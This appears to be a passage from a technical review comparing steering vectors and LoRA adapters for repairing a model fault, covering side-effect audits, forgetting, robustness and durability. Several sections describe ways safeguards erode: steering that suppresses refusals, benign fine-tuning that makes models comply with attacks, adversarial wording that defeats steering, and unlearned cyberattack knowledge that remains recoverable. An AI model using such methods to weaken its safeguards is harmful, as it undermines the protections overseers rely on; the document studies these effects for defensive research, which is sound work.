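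If the gated vector matched the adapter and both beat the trained vector, the gate would explain the adapter's advantage, and the developer could keep a direction that also works as a detector. If the trained vector did as well as the adapter on both kinds of user, later layers would already be distinguishing between them and the gate would be unnecessary. Hsu and colleagues tested three of the four methods, or close variants of them, but they intervened at every layer and aimed to induce new behaviour.

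## Audits of what else changes

A developer testing whether a correction works knows what to look for, but side effects could appear anywhere. An audit therefore has to choose what to measure, and each of the usual measures misses some side effects.

Audits most often use capability benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K. Their questions have right answers, so scoring is quick and objective. But they test only knowledge and reasoning, and a correction can change how the model behaves toward users without affecting either.

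Safety tests measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. They also need to include harmless requests to catch excessive refusal. These tests cover only the kinds of attack their designers thought of.

A judge model scores unrelated behaviours by rating replies for traits such as conciseness. These scores can detect changes in behaviour that has no right answer, but they depend on the judge and can't detect a change unless the prompts elicit the behaviour. For example, coding questions won't show that a model has become worse at comforting people.

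Divergence from the original model needs neither a judge nor a list of behaviours. At each token of some ordinary text, the developer compares the original model's probabilities p with the corrected model's probabilities q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

The sum runs over every token t that could come next, and the developer averages the result over the text. Suppose the original model gives "helium" a probability of 0.9 and "hydrogen" 0.1, and the corrected model gives each 0.5. The divergence at that token is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be the same if the two words were "Sure" and "Certainly", even though that change would be harmless. If this were the only token in 1,000 to change, the average would be 0.0004, which is easy to overlook.

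It is also unclear how well KL divergence predicts lost abilities. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that forgetting closely tracked the KL divergence measured on the new task, regardless of the training method. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an R² of 0.96 for this result. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27, and some models with a larger divergence forgot less. It notes that the earlier evidence came mostly from synthetic tasks. Its own estimates used 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation.

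To check a repair for side effects, the developer should measure the KL divergence between the original and repaired models on prompts where the output should stay the same. This excludes prompts where the user suggests hydrogen, because the repair is supposed to change the output there.

### Steering and 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour changes 66 others. They worked as follows with Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B:

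1. Compute a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and add it at one middle layer. Keep only the vectors that reliably change their own behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 in the three models.
2. For each vector, find the widest range of strengths at which the text doesn't degenerate.
3. Generate four replies to each of 96 prompts at five strengths across that range.
4. Have a judge model score every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours, and fit a line to show how each score changes with strength.

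Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. The median side effect moved the score by 0.20–0.25 points over the whole range of steering strengths. Steering in random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, so the effects don't come just from disturbing the model. Scores changed almost linearly with steering strength, so a developer who used a quarter of the range would expect a median change of around 0.05 points.

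A single pattern, ranging from terse replies to replies with more explanation and initiative, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Response length alone accounted for at most 19% of the effects. Someone steering a model should therefore check early whether it has started to explain too much or too little, though removing this pattern left roughly half of the significant effects largely unchanged.

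Steering effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering either one significantly changed the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases.

Cosine similarity is a poor predictor of whether two steering vectors will interfere, though it's common to assume that dissimilar ones won't. It is the same whichever vector comes first, so it can't predict when two vectors will have opposite effects on each other's target behavior. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best variant that Ong and colleagues tried explained 23%. Low similarity to the model's refusal direction was no evidence that a vector would leave refusals unchanged.

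Their own forecast separates the direction that causes a behaviour from the direction that reveals it:

predicted effect of i on j = (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

Here vᵢ is the steering vector, W is a matrix that estimates how a shift has changed by a later layer, and rⱼ is a probe that detects behaviour j at that layer. Fitting W and the probes requires no steered text. For the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. It predicted the size of effects less accurately than a baseline based only on which behaviours tend to move. The forecast is useful for deciding what to test first, but a developer still has to run the tests.

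All these scores depend on the judge model. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings matched the first judge's ordering on only four of fifteen headline behaviours. Users could therefore notice many more or fewer side effects than the scores suggest.

### Pricing a shift

Some directions in the residual stream are probably safer to disturb than others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, give each possible shift a cost. If h is the original activation and x the steered one, then

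cost = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where Σ, the second-moment matrix, is the average of ggᵀ over activations g from reference text. The cost equals the average of (g·(x − h))², so a shift is expensive when it lines up with activations that the model often produces.

The COAST method fixes how closely x must align with the steering direction, keeps x the same length as h, and searches for the x that minimizes the objective. For example, an activation might have three numbers, h = (0.6, 0.8, 0), with a steering direction of (0, 0, 1) and a target of raising the third number to 0.6. If the three numbers vary independently around zero in ordinary text, and the first one's average square is nine times that of each of the others, then Σ is proportional to a diagonal matrix with entries 9, 1 and 1.

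| Method | Steered activation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate straight towards the direction | (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) | 9(0.12²) + 0.16² + 0.60² = 0.52 |
| COAST | about (0.57, 0.56, 0.60) | 9(0.03²) + 0.24² + 0.60² = 0.43 |

Both activations have length 1 and the same alignment with the steering direction. COAST makes room for the third number by shrinking the second, which has fewer side effects than shrinking the first.

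Accuracy on six small benchmarks fell as the measured shift grew, with correlations stronger than −0.9 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. These correlations are weaker support for the measure than they appear, because the points came from steering at different strengths, and almost any measure of the shift's size would rise as accuracy fell.

COAST was up to 20% more accurate than adding a vector when both were equally good at making models answer harmful requests. But its average accuracy was within 0.4 points of plain rotation's on all four models tested, and the two methods steered about equally well. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length constant, which doesn't require Σ.

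The idea itself also has a gap, because Σ measures how common a direction is, not how much it matters. If the reference text rarely shows a model correcting a user, damage to that ability will score close to zero.

### Entangled safety behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered the models to hallucinate less, to show less bias, or to stop refusing harmful requests. They then measured nine areas of behaviour with 18 datasets and summarised the side effects as

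entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

with the average taken over the datasets outside the steered area. Squaring means that an unintended improvement counts as much as an unintended loss.

Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% whatever the researchers steered, so a developer who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have missed nearly all of the side effects. Moral and political judgements changed the most, along with social behaviours such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep talking. Entanglement in these areas exceeded 10% in Llama and reached about 5% in the other two models. The worst single loss in social behaviour was 76%.

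The side effects were also hard to predict from the behaviour being targeted. Steering against hallucination moved political answers as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Suppressing refusals made Llama much worse at moral judgements but hardly changed Qwen. Some of the largest effects came from suppressing refusals, which is an attack on the model's safeguards, so they shouldn't count heavily against steering as a way of correcting faults.

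In their standard setting, Siu and colleagues rejected any combination of layer and steering strength that raised KL above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. If only two tokens were possible, a KL of 0.1 would be roughly the effect of lowering one token's probability from 0.9 to 0.72. They measured KL only at the last token, so the filter can't detect a reply that begins normally and goes wrong later. Even so, removing the filter often more than doubled entanglement, though it also made steering against hallucination and refusal work better.

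### What LoRA forgets

Fine-tuning has a longer record of audits, mostly of forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, using either full fine-tuning or adapters on every matrix type. They measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

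After training on programming questions and answers, full fine-tuning scored 0.414 on these tests, while a rank-64 adapter scored 0.509. The adapter also learned less. It scored 0.417 on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, compared with 0.358 at rank 16 and 0.498 at rank 256, which was about the same as full fine-tuning. In mathematics, the rank-256 adapter forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues therefore describe rank as a way to trade learning against forgetting.

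Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause in the weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces, σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are singular vectors and the singular value σᵢ gives the piece's size. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the existing pieces, while LoRA often added large new ones, called intruder dimensions. A singular vector of the tuned matrix counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity to every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold.

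It's unsurprising that an adapter can do this. A low-rank adapter has to put its whole change into a few directions, and in 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 to any given vector.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers shrank the largest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, shrinking these intruders to 30% of their size removed 33.3% of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.1%. Shrinking original pieces of similar size made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders cause forgetting, and it suggests a way to reduce forgetting in an already trained adapter that takes little computation.

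LoRA's advantage also depends on its settings. With a high learning rate, adapters had more intruder dimensions and forgot more than full fine-tuning did.

The advantage disappeared when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small text-classification model, on six tasks in turn and merged each adapter before starting the next. LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the lowest ranks did worst. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, a similar model, with average forgetting of 0.6% for LoRA and 19.9% for full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning finished with higher accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so the LoRA model must have learned much less in the first place, which partly explains why it forgot less.

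### Harmless data and lost refusals

An adapter can also weaken a model's safeguards even when its training data is harmless. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report that 100 harmless examples can make a model comply with many attacks, while its general abilities decline only mildly. LoRA reduced the loss of safety early in training, but protected less as training continued. They trace the damage to output-side MLP modules, which may include the late down matrices that Yang and colleagues recommend editing. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found substantial safety losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on school mathematics.

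In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), however, a small Llama model's refusal rate rose from 82% to 95% after harmless LoRA training.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for part of the disagreement. It started with 100 ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset and rewrote each one in four ways, which the model was increasingly likely to refuse. It paired every version with the original harmless answer, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set with the same LoRA settings:

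| Training requests | Refused before training | Harm score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1.00 |
| Rewrite 1 | 6% | 1.07 |
| Rewrite 2 | 18% | 1.62 |
| Rewrite 3 | 49% | 1.72 |
| Rewrite 4 | 88% | 2.03 |

The untrained model scored 1.01. The answers were the same throughout, so the damage depended on how often training overrode the model's tendency to refuse. The experiment used only one random seed, but the steady rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Repairing excessive refusal would require training on this kind of example, so it is riskier than repairing sycophancy.

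### Many edits in a row

A developer may apply dozens of corrections to the same model. The most extreme evidence of how corrections accumulate comes from editing facts, where *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compares leading methods over 10,000 edits. Applying the edits one after another made the model forget earlier edits and lose general ability, while applying them all in one batch remained effective. The paper also derives a sequential method whose result at each step is identical to that of a batch edit. The damage therefore comes from calculating each update without fully accounting for the previous ones, rather than from applying edits sequentially.

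In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's general ability declines as repeated edits disrupt the largest singular directions of its original weights. Protecting those directions substantially preserved general ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

Another defence requires each weight change ΔW to satisfy ΔWk = 0 for every input k that represents a fact worth keeping. The edited matrix then gives the same output for those facts as before. The developer can only sample these inputs, so the protection is approximate. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) cites work showing that the unintended changes to those outputs accumulate over successive edits.

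Shorter sequences of edits can be fairly safe. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained new facts into models in five successive batches. Earlier edits weakened only modestly, and the edited models' MMLU scores did not fall. A developer with several faults to fix should still keep the examples from each repair and train on them together where possible.

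### Traces in unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects in text unrelated to the training. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through the original and fine-tuned models and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the averages into words and also used them as steering vectors.

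An AI agent used this information to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. It identified the general subject for 91% of them after at most five exchanges with the models. An agent that could only chat identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

The traces did some harm. When the researchers replaced that part of the activation with the original model's, predictions worsened on the training data but improved on ordinary text in two of the three models tested. They interpret this as overfitting, because all the training documents share a subject and a constant push towards that subject reduces the loss. The same test would be a quick way to check whether a repair for sycophancy has added a constant push towards disagreement.

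Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduced the traces. One unrelated document for every ten training documents made a large difference, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer identify the subject reliably. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, even the one-to-ten mix weakened the false facts that training was meant to plant. The researchers also warn that removing the readable trace may leave other problems.

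### What the remedies cost

For fine-tuning, the main remedies for unwanted side effects are replay data (examples of what the model should keep doing), penalties on change, and smaller adapters. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) tests a penalty that weights each change by how much it is likely to damage existing abilities, much as COAST weights shifts in activation. For steering, the remedies are to lower the strength, add a constraint such as COAST's, or steer only when a set condition is met.

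| Remedy | Reported benefit | Cost to the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Replay data | Much weaker traces of narrow training | Weaker learning, especially in one small Llama model |
| KL penalty | Kept bad medical advice from spreading to other subjects | Little on medical questions, though the narrow solution was less stable |
| Weighted penalty on LoRA | About 4 points less forgetting | Less or slower learning |
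| Rank 16 instead of 256 | Less forgetting in a single training run | HumanEval score of 0.358 instead of 0.498 |
| Lower steering strength | Smaller side effects | Weaker correction |
| COAST's constraint | Higher accuracy than adding a vector | Little, but also little gain over rotation |
| Conditional steering | Fewer side effects at similar effectiveness for refusal | Errors when the condition misjudges a prompt |

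Replay can undo most of the correction when a model is fragile, as Zhang, Sleight and Benton found with Llama. The content of the replay data matters as much as the amount. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples could restore refusals. Similarly, examples in which the user is right should do more to prevent over-correction than the same number of web pages.

If the correction and its side effects both scale almost linearly with steering strength, as Ong and colleagues found for the behaviours they studied, halving the strength roughly halves both, so weaker steering is no more selective.

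Conditional steering can do better than steering every prompt because it leaves some prompts unchanged. Siu and colleagues tested a version that steers only when a prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference vector. It suppressed refusals as effectively as steering without the KL filter, and had nearly as few side effects as steering with the filter. It did badly on bias because the bias prompts were too similar to ordinary instructions, so the condition triggered on both. The hydrogen and helium prompts differ by a single word, so a condition based on general similarity would probably trigger on both of them too.

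### Why the damage figures aren't comparable

Audits of steering often include strong interventions. Ong and colleagues report changes across the widest usable range of strengths, and the COAST results average over rotations from 0° to 180°. The standard setting in SteeringSafety is an exception because it uses a KL filter. The forgetting figures for LoRA come from training on broad tasks such as programming, rather than from narrow repairs. Biderman and colleagues made up to 16 passes through a dataset of 73 million tokens, whereas the deception repair in Gemma used at most 2,600 examples.

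The two literatures also use different scales. A change of 0.2 points in a judge's rating can't be converted into a drop in a common-sense score, so their results can't show which method does less damage to a model with one small fault. To compare the methods on the helium fault, a developer could adjust an adapter and a steering vector until each corrected the same share of wrong answers, say 80%, and then run the same audit on both.

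## Tests of whether the correction holds

Even when an audit finds no serious side effects, the correction itself may be unreliable. For the helium fault, there are five things to test:

1. Individual inputs: does the correction help on each question, or only on average?
2. New prompts: does it work when the user applies pressure in other words, or when the developer changes the system prompt?
3. Attacks: does it work when someone searches for wording that defeats it?
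4. Repetition: would other examples or another random seed produce the same correction?
5. Later training: does it remain after the developer trains the model on something else?

A correction can pass some of these tests and fail others. Researchers have mostly used different tests for steering vectors than for weight changes.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

A correction that works on average can still make some answers worse. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked for such cases in difference-of-means steering. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 sets of two-option questions about personality traits, sycophancy and other behaviours. For each question they measured

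m = (logit of the answer that shows the behaviour) − (logit of the other answer)

at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a line. If the slope is positive, more steering makes the behaviour more likely, as intended. On several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope.

The answer format explains some of this. Tan and colleagues randomised whether option A or option B showed the behaviour, so that the vector wouldn't just represent a letter. The models were still easier to steer when the intended answer was one letter rather than the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. Randomising the letters therefore doesn't remove the bias, so a developer should check the results for each letter separately.

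In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt and tested them on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Vectors from all seven kinds worked on average, but steering moved about a third of the answers the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Steering can move an answer the wrong way without making it wrong. If the logit for "helium" is 5 higher than the logit for "hydrogen" and steering reduces the gap to 4.5, the model still answers "helium". Steering therefore probably changes well under a third of the answers from right to wrong.

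Braun and colleagues found two predictors of failure, one of which is how well the differences for individual pairs agree in direction. For example, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to that average. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 to it, so the resulting vector represents neither pair well.

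The other predictor is how clearly the two sets of activations separate along the steering vector. Steering had larger effects and moved fewer answers the wrong way on datasets with better agreement and clearer separation.

A developer can calculate both measures from the training examples before steering anything. They predict which behaviours are hard to steer, but not which users will get a worse answer. Nguyen and colleagues' results showed that separation isn't a safe way to choose a layer.

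### New prompts and other models

Tan and colleagues also computed vectors from ordinary prompts and applied them to prompts with an added instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that had worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both kinds of prompt. This is a problem for repairs, because a developer needs steering most where the model doesn't already behave as intended.

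In SteerScope, LoRA kept most of its gain in unfamiliar languages but did more harm there.

A method that works on one model may also fail on another. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods that earlier papers had tried on only a few models:

- DoLa favours tokens whose probability rises most between an earlier layer and the last one. It doesn't add a vector.
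- A function vector is the average output of selected attention heads on prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms. Adding it should make the model do the task without examples.
- A task vector is an activation recorded from a prompt with worked examples, which replaces the activation at the same layer in a new prompt.

They tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models didn't improve and some got worse.

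The original DoLa paper reported results only for the first generation of Llama. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed a gain there, from 26% to 32% on one TruthfulQA measure. Of the nine other models they tried, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse, even with the best settings for each model.

None of these methods is difference-of-means steering, so the results are only indirect evidence about it. More encouragingly, Tan and colleagues found that the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both of their models, though they tested only two.

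### Strengths that nobody tested

Developers usually test a few steering strengths and assume that the effect changes smoothly between and beyond them. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail. Hewitt used gradient descent to train one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, at four different strengths. At each of these strengths, the model performed only the task trained for that strength.

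The same steering direction can have different effects at different strengths because later layers respond nonlinearly. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(c − 3), where c is the steering strength, outputs 0 at strengths 1 and 2 but 1 at strength 4. If enough neurons switch on at different strengths, the effects can be completely different.

In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered towards a different task. When added together, they steered towards an unrelated third task. Testing two corrections separately therefore can't show that they are safe together.

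Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the experiments don't show how often it happens without such training. He rejects the objection that trained vectors are less natural than averages of activations, partly because they steer better. That is a fair reply to the claim that they don't count as steering vectors, but it doesn't show that the effect is common. Ong and colleagues found nearly linear changes across the usable range of strengths for their difference-of-means vectors.

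A developer can reasonably estimate the effect at a strength between two tested strengths that are close together, but should not extrapolate beyond the tested range.

A vector's label is also a poor guide to its effect at a new strength. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse-autoencoder features. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. The autoencoder may have represented some concepts poorly, but a vector can produce a behaviour without matching the feature that seems to represent it.

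Adapters need similar caution because a developer can scale them beyond the strength used in training. A rank-1 adapter's strength also varies with the input through a·x, so an unfamiliar input that makes a·x unusually large could push the model into a range that nobody has tested.

### Attacks on steering

In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (June 2026), Le and Le tested whether small changes to a prompt could defeat steering. They used four steering methods, including difference of means, on five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. The prompts were yes-or-no questions about six persona traits.

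Each attack worked roughly as follows:

1. Take a question to which the steered model gives the intended answer a probability above 0.3.
2. Swap words for similar ones or alter some characters, keeping the meaning close to the original according to a similarity score.
3. Keep the changes that most reduce the probability of the intended answer.
4. Stop once that probability falls below 0.3.

The most useful measure is directional robustness, the share of attacked questions on which steering still pushes the answer the right way. It compares the steered and unsteered models on the same attacked question, so it separates the failure of steering from the attack's effect on the model itself. Directional robustness fell by up to 64%.

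The confidence figures look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. For one trait in Qwen3-14B, difference-of-means steering gave the intended answer an average probability of 0.88 before the attacks and 0.23 afterwards. The attack was designed to stop just below 0.3, so a low final figure is expected. The unsteered model already gave that answer a probability of 0.81 on the original questions, so the attack mostly had to lower a probability that was high even without steering. Attacking the unsteered model in the same way would show how much steering changed its vulnerability.

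Le and Le also altered the examples used to choose a steering layer, and LayerNavigator's choice shifted by up to 17 layers. This shift could seriously weaken a correction, but it could matter very little if several layers steer about equally well.

Computing the vectors from altered prompts partly restored the steering effect for two of the four methods in the medium and large models. LayerNavigator still didn't find the best layer for the new vectors.

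These attacks search for the most harmful wording, so ordinary typing errors should cause fewer failures. Tan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which steering resisted attacks that broke prompting and fine-tuning. Steering may therefore withstand some attacks and not others, which is a good reason to test it against the kinds a model is likely to face. Qin and colleagues tried and failed to find realistic backdoor triggers by steering, which suggests that faults with hidden triggers are a separate difficulty.

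### Different examples and different seeds

Training an adapter twice on the same data can give different results, because the matrix A starts with random numbers and training usually shuffles the examples. Calculating a difference of means involves no randomness once the examples are chosen.

The choice of examples affects both fine-tuning and steering. When Braun and colleagues computed steering vectors from 5 to 30 examples, vectors for the same behaviour varied so much between samples that the researchers couldn't compare different kinds of prompt. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from different samples had cosine similarities above 0.99.

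Using more examples makes a steering vector stable but doesn't ensure that it moves answers the right way. Braun and colleagues used 250 examples for each of their main vectors, and about a third of answers still moved the wrong way. Vectors made from different kinds of prompt also pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but performed about equally well.

The evidence for adapters is less direct. In SteerScope, the choice of examples affected LoRA's results more than it affected those of difference-of-means steering. The agents' reruns in Anthropic's August study suggest that training results also vary from run to run.

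To measure the effect of the random seed, a developer should train several adapters that differ only in their seed and report the worst result as well as the average.

### Edits that work only on the test

Some weight edits may not work outside the benchmark at all. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct models' wrong answers to questions. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model and scored it in two ways.

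The usual test for edits uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer while it predicts the next one. The model's own earlier words therefore have no effect on its later ones, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains. Suppose the correct answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" is "Horacio Coppola", and the edited model would start with "Walter". Teacher forcing replaces "Walter" with "Horacio" before the model predicts the next word. The model may then correctly predict "Coppola" and get half the marks, although by itself it would have named the wrong man.

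The usual test also cuts the reply to the length of the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola", a model that writes "Horacio Coppola and Walter Peterhans" would get full marks.

The realistic test lets the model write its own answer until it stops naturally, and another language model judges the result. These are the scores for Llama-2-7B-chat:

| Editing method | Usual test | Realistic test |
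|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% |

The average on the realistic test is 38.5%. The same change in scoring also caused large drops on two older benchmarks, so harder questions don't explain the gap. GRACE and WISE did badly mainly because their edited models often gave the correct answer and then continued with false information. These models had learned more than their scores suggest, but a user would still have received a wrong reply.

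When Yang, Sun and colleagues applied 1,000 edits to the same model one after another, the average success rate fell to about 10%.

None of the six methods is an ordinary LoRA adapter, so these figures don't measure how well LoRA repairs a habit. But the test's weakness is also relevant to Tan, Braun and Le, who all measured steering by comparing the scores of two possible answers. The higher-scoring answer can differ from what a model writes by itself. A developer should test the helium correction on complete replies, including what comes after the word "helium".

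### After more training

A developer may repair a model and later fine-tune it for something unrelated. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) studied what then happens to edited facts by editing four models, including Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and fine-tuning them on other question-answering tasks.

Most edits became less reliable after unrelated LoRA training. For example, AlphaEdit, a method that tries to leave other facts unchanged, was tested with 1,000 edits to Llama-2. 93.2% of the edits worked before the training and 50.5% worked after it.

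AlphaEdit's protection against side effects may make its edits more fragile. It writes them in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. Cheng and colleagues suggest that later training can overwrite these directions freely, because doing so doesn't increase the loss on the new task. AlphaEdit lost 35.4 points after 100 edits and LoRA training, while MEMIT, which doesn't restrict its edits this way, lost 9.7 in the same model.

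On average, full fine-tuning reduced the success rate by 38.1% of its original value, compared with 28.7% for LoRA. The average is a poor guide for any particular model, because the reduction from full fine-tuning was 4.5% in GPT-J and 74.4% in Llama-2.

The exact size of the losses is also uncertain. In one experiment with GPT-J, the success rate fell from 89.8% to 50.0%, which should mean that at least 44% of the working edits failed, but Cheng and colleagues count only 25.3% as lost. The two measures probably differ in how partly correct answers are scored.

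*On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) compares edited facts with facts a model had learned in its original training. Editing GPT-2 XL reduced its recall of the original facts from 100% to about 80%. Further training hardly changed this figure, but the model forgot the edited facts more readily.

The two studies reached opposite results on whether freezing the edited layers protects an edit. Wen and Zhang found that it helped. When they trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, the model kept edited facts as well as original ones. Cheng and colleagues found that it hurt in Llama-2. After they trained every layer, 90.6% of edits worked, compared with 60.3% after they trained only the layers without edits. They suggest that training fewer layers causes larger changes in each. Both results may be right, because Wen and Zhang used another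 model and put each edit in a single layer.

In both studies, training only the edited layers was harmful. It is safest to include examples of the repair in any later training data, then rerun the original tests.

These experiments concern facts, and a corrected habit may be more or less durable. Brief retraining almost eliminated the misalignment planted in GPT-4o, so the effects of narrow training can be short-lived, and a corrected habit can probably disappear just as quickly.

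Later training can't overwrite a steering vector, because the vector isn't in the weights, but the training can change the layers that respond to the vector. Results so far are mixed. The honesty vector for Llama still worked after harmful fine-tuning, but Sinii and colleagues' vectors transferred well between some related models and badly between others.

### Knowledge that is still there

A correction can also fail by only hiding the original problem. In November 2026, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of the Anthropic Fellows programme published a study of unlearning, which tries to make a model forget dangerous material while keeping its other abilities. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), they examined 23 public models from which other training had supposedly removed knowledge useful for cyberattacks.

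On a standard test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy fell towards the level of guessing. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

The paper concludes that some methods disrupt how the model computes an answer when the text is about cybersecurity. With others, the model seems to compute the answer and then suppress it in later layers. In both cases, a low score on the standard test doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge.

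14 is the number of models, not the number of unlearning methods. The study didn't test whether these models could help someone carry out an attack. The business site Inc. Russia points out that the study also doesn't show that complete removal is impossible.

Whether it is enough to suppress a fault without removing it depends on the fault. Suppression isn't enough for dangerous knowledge, because someone may find a way to bring the knowledge back. It may be enough for the helium fault, since users only need the model to stop giving in. But a suppressed habit could return after later training, so a developer should use more than one kind of test to check for it. Steering doesn't change the weights, so it can only suppress a fault.

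### Using the corrections in practice

Steering vectors and adapters also fail in different ways once a model is in use. A developer can switch a steering vector off or change its strength for a single request, but the software has to add the vector each time the model runs. If a software update leaves the vector out, the fault returns in full, and a developer can't detect the omission by checking the weights.

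A merged adapter is part of the model's weights and needs no special software. This matters for open models, because people who download only the weights would get the adapter but not a separate steering vector. The disadvantage is that a merged adapter applies to every request at the same strength.

Keeping an adapter separate is a compromise. Cheng and colleagues note that cloud providers and model hubs distribute adapters as small add-ons, so a company can keep one base model and choose an adapter for each client or task.

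| | Steering vector | Separate adapter | Merged adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength can change per request | Yes | Yes, with suitable software | No |
| Needs extra software at run time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Included in a copy of the weights | No | No | Yes |
| How to remove it | Stop adding it | Unload it | Restore the old weights or subtract the adapter |

For the helium fault, a company might start with a separate adapter and merge it only after it has worked well for some time. The company should still keep the original weights, because further training makes a merged adapter hard to remove cleanly.

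### Tests run on only one method

The evidence about individual inputs comes from steering studies. Tan and Braun counted the answers that steering moved the wrong way, while the studies that used LoRA to repair sycophancy and deception reported overall scores. An adapter that fixed 30 answers and broke 10 would get the same overall score as one that fixed 20 and broke none. Comparing each answer before and after the repair would be enough to tell them apart.

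Le and Le's attacks likewise covered four steering methods but no adapters. To compare steering with adapters fairly, a researcher would have to run a new search for attack wording against each correction, because wording that defeats a vector may not defeat an adapter. The researcher should also run the same search on the unrepaired model.

In their studies of later training, Cheng, Wen and their colleagues tracked edited facts but did not test steering vectors or LoRA repairs of a habit. A direct test would repair the helium fault in one copy of the model with a LoRA adapter and in another with a steering vector, fine-tune both copies on the same unrelated task, and count how many users could again persuade each one to answer "hydrogen".
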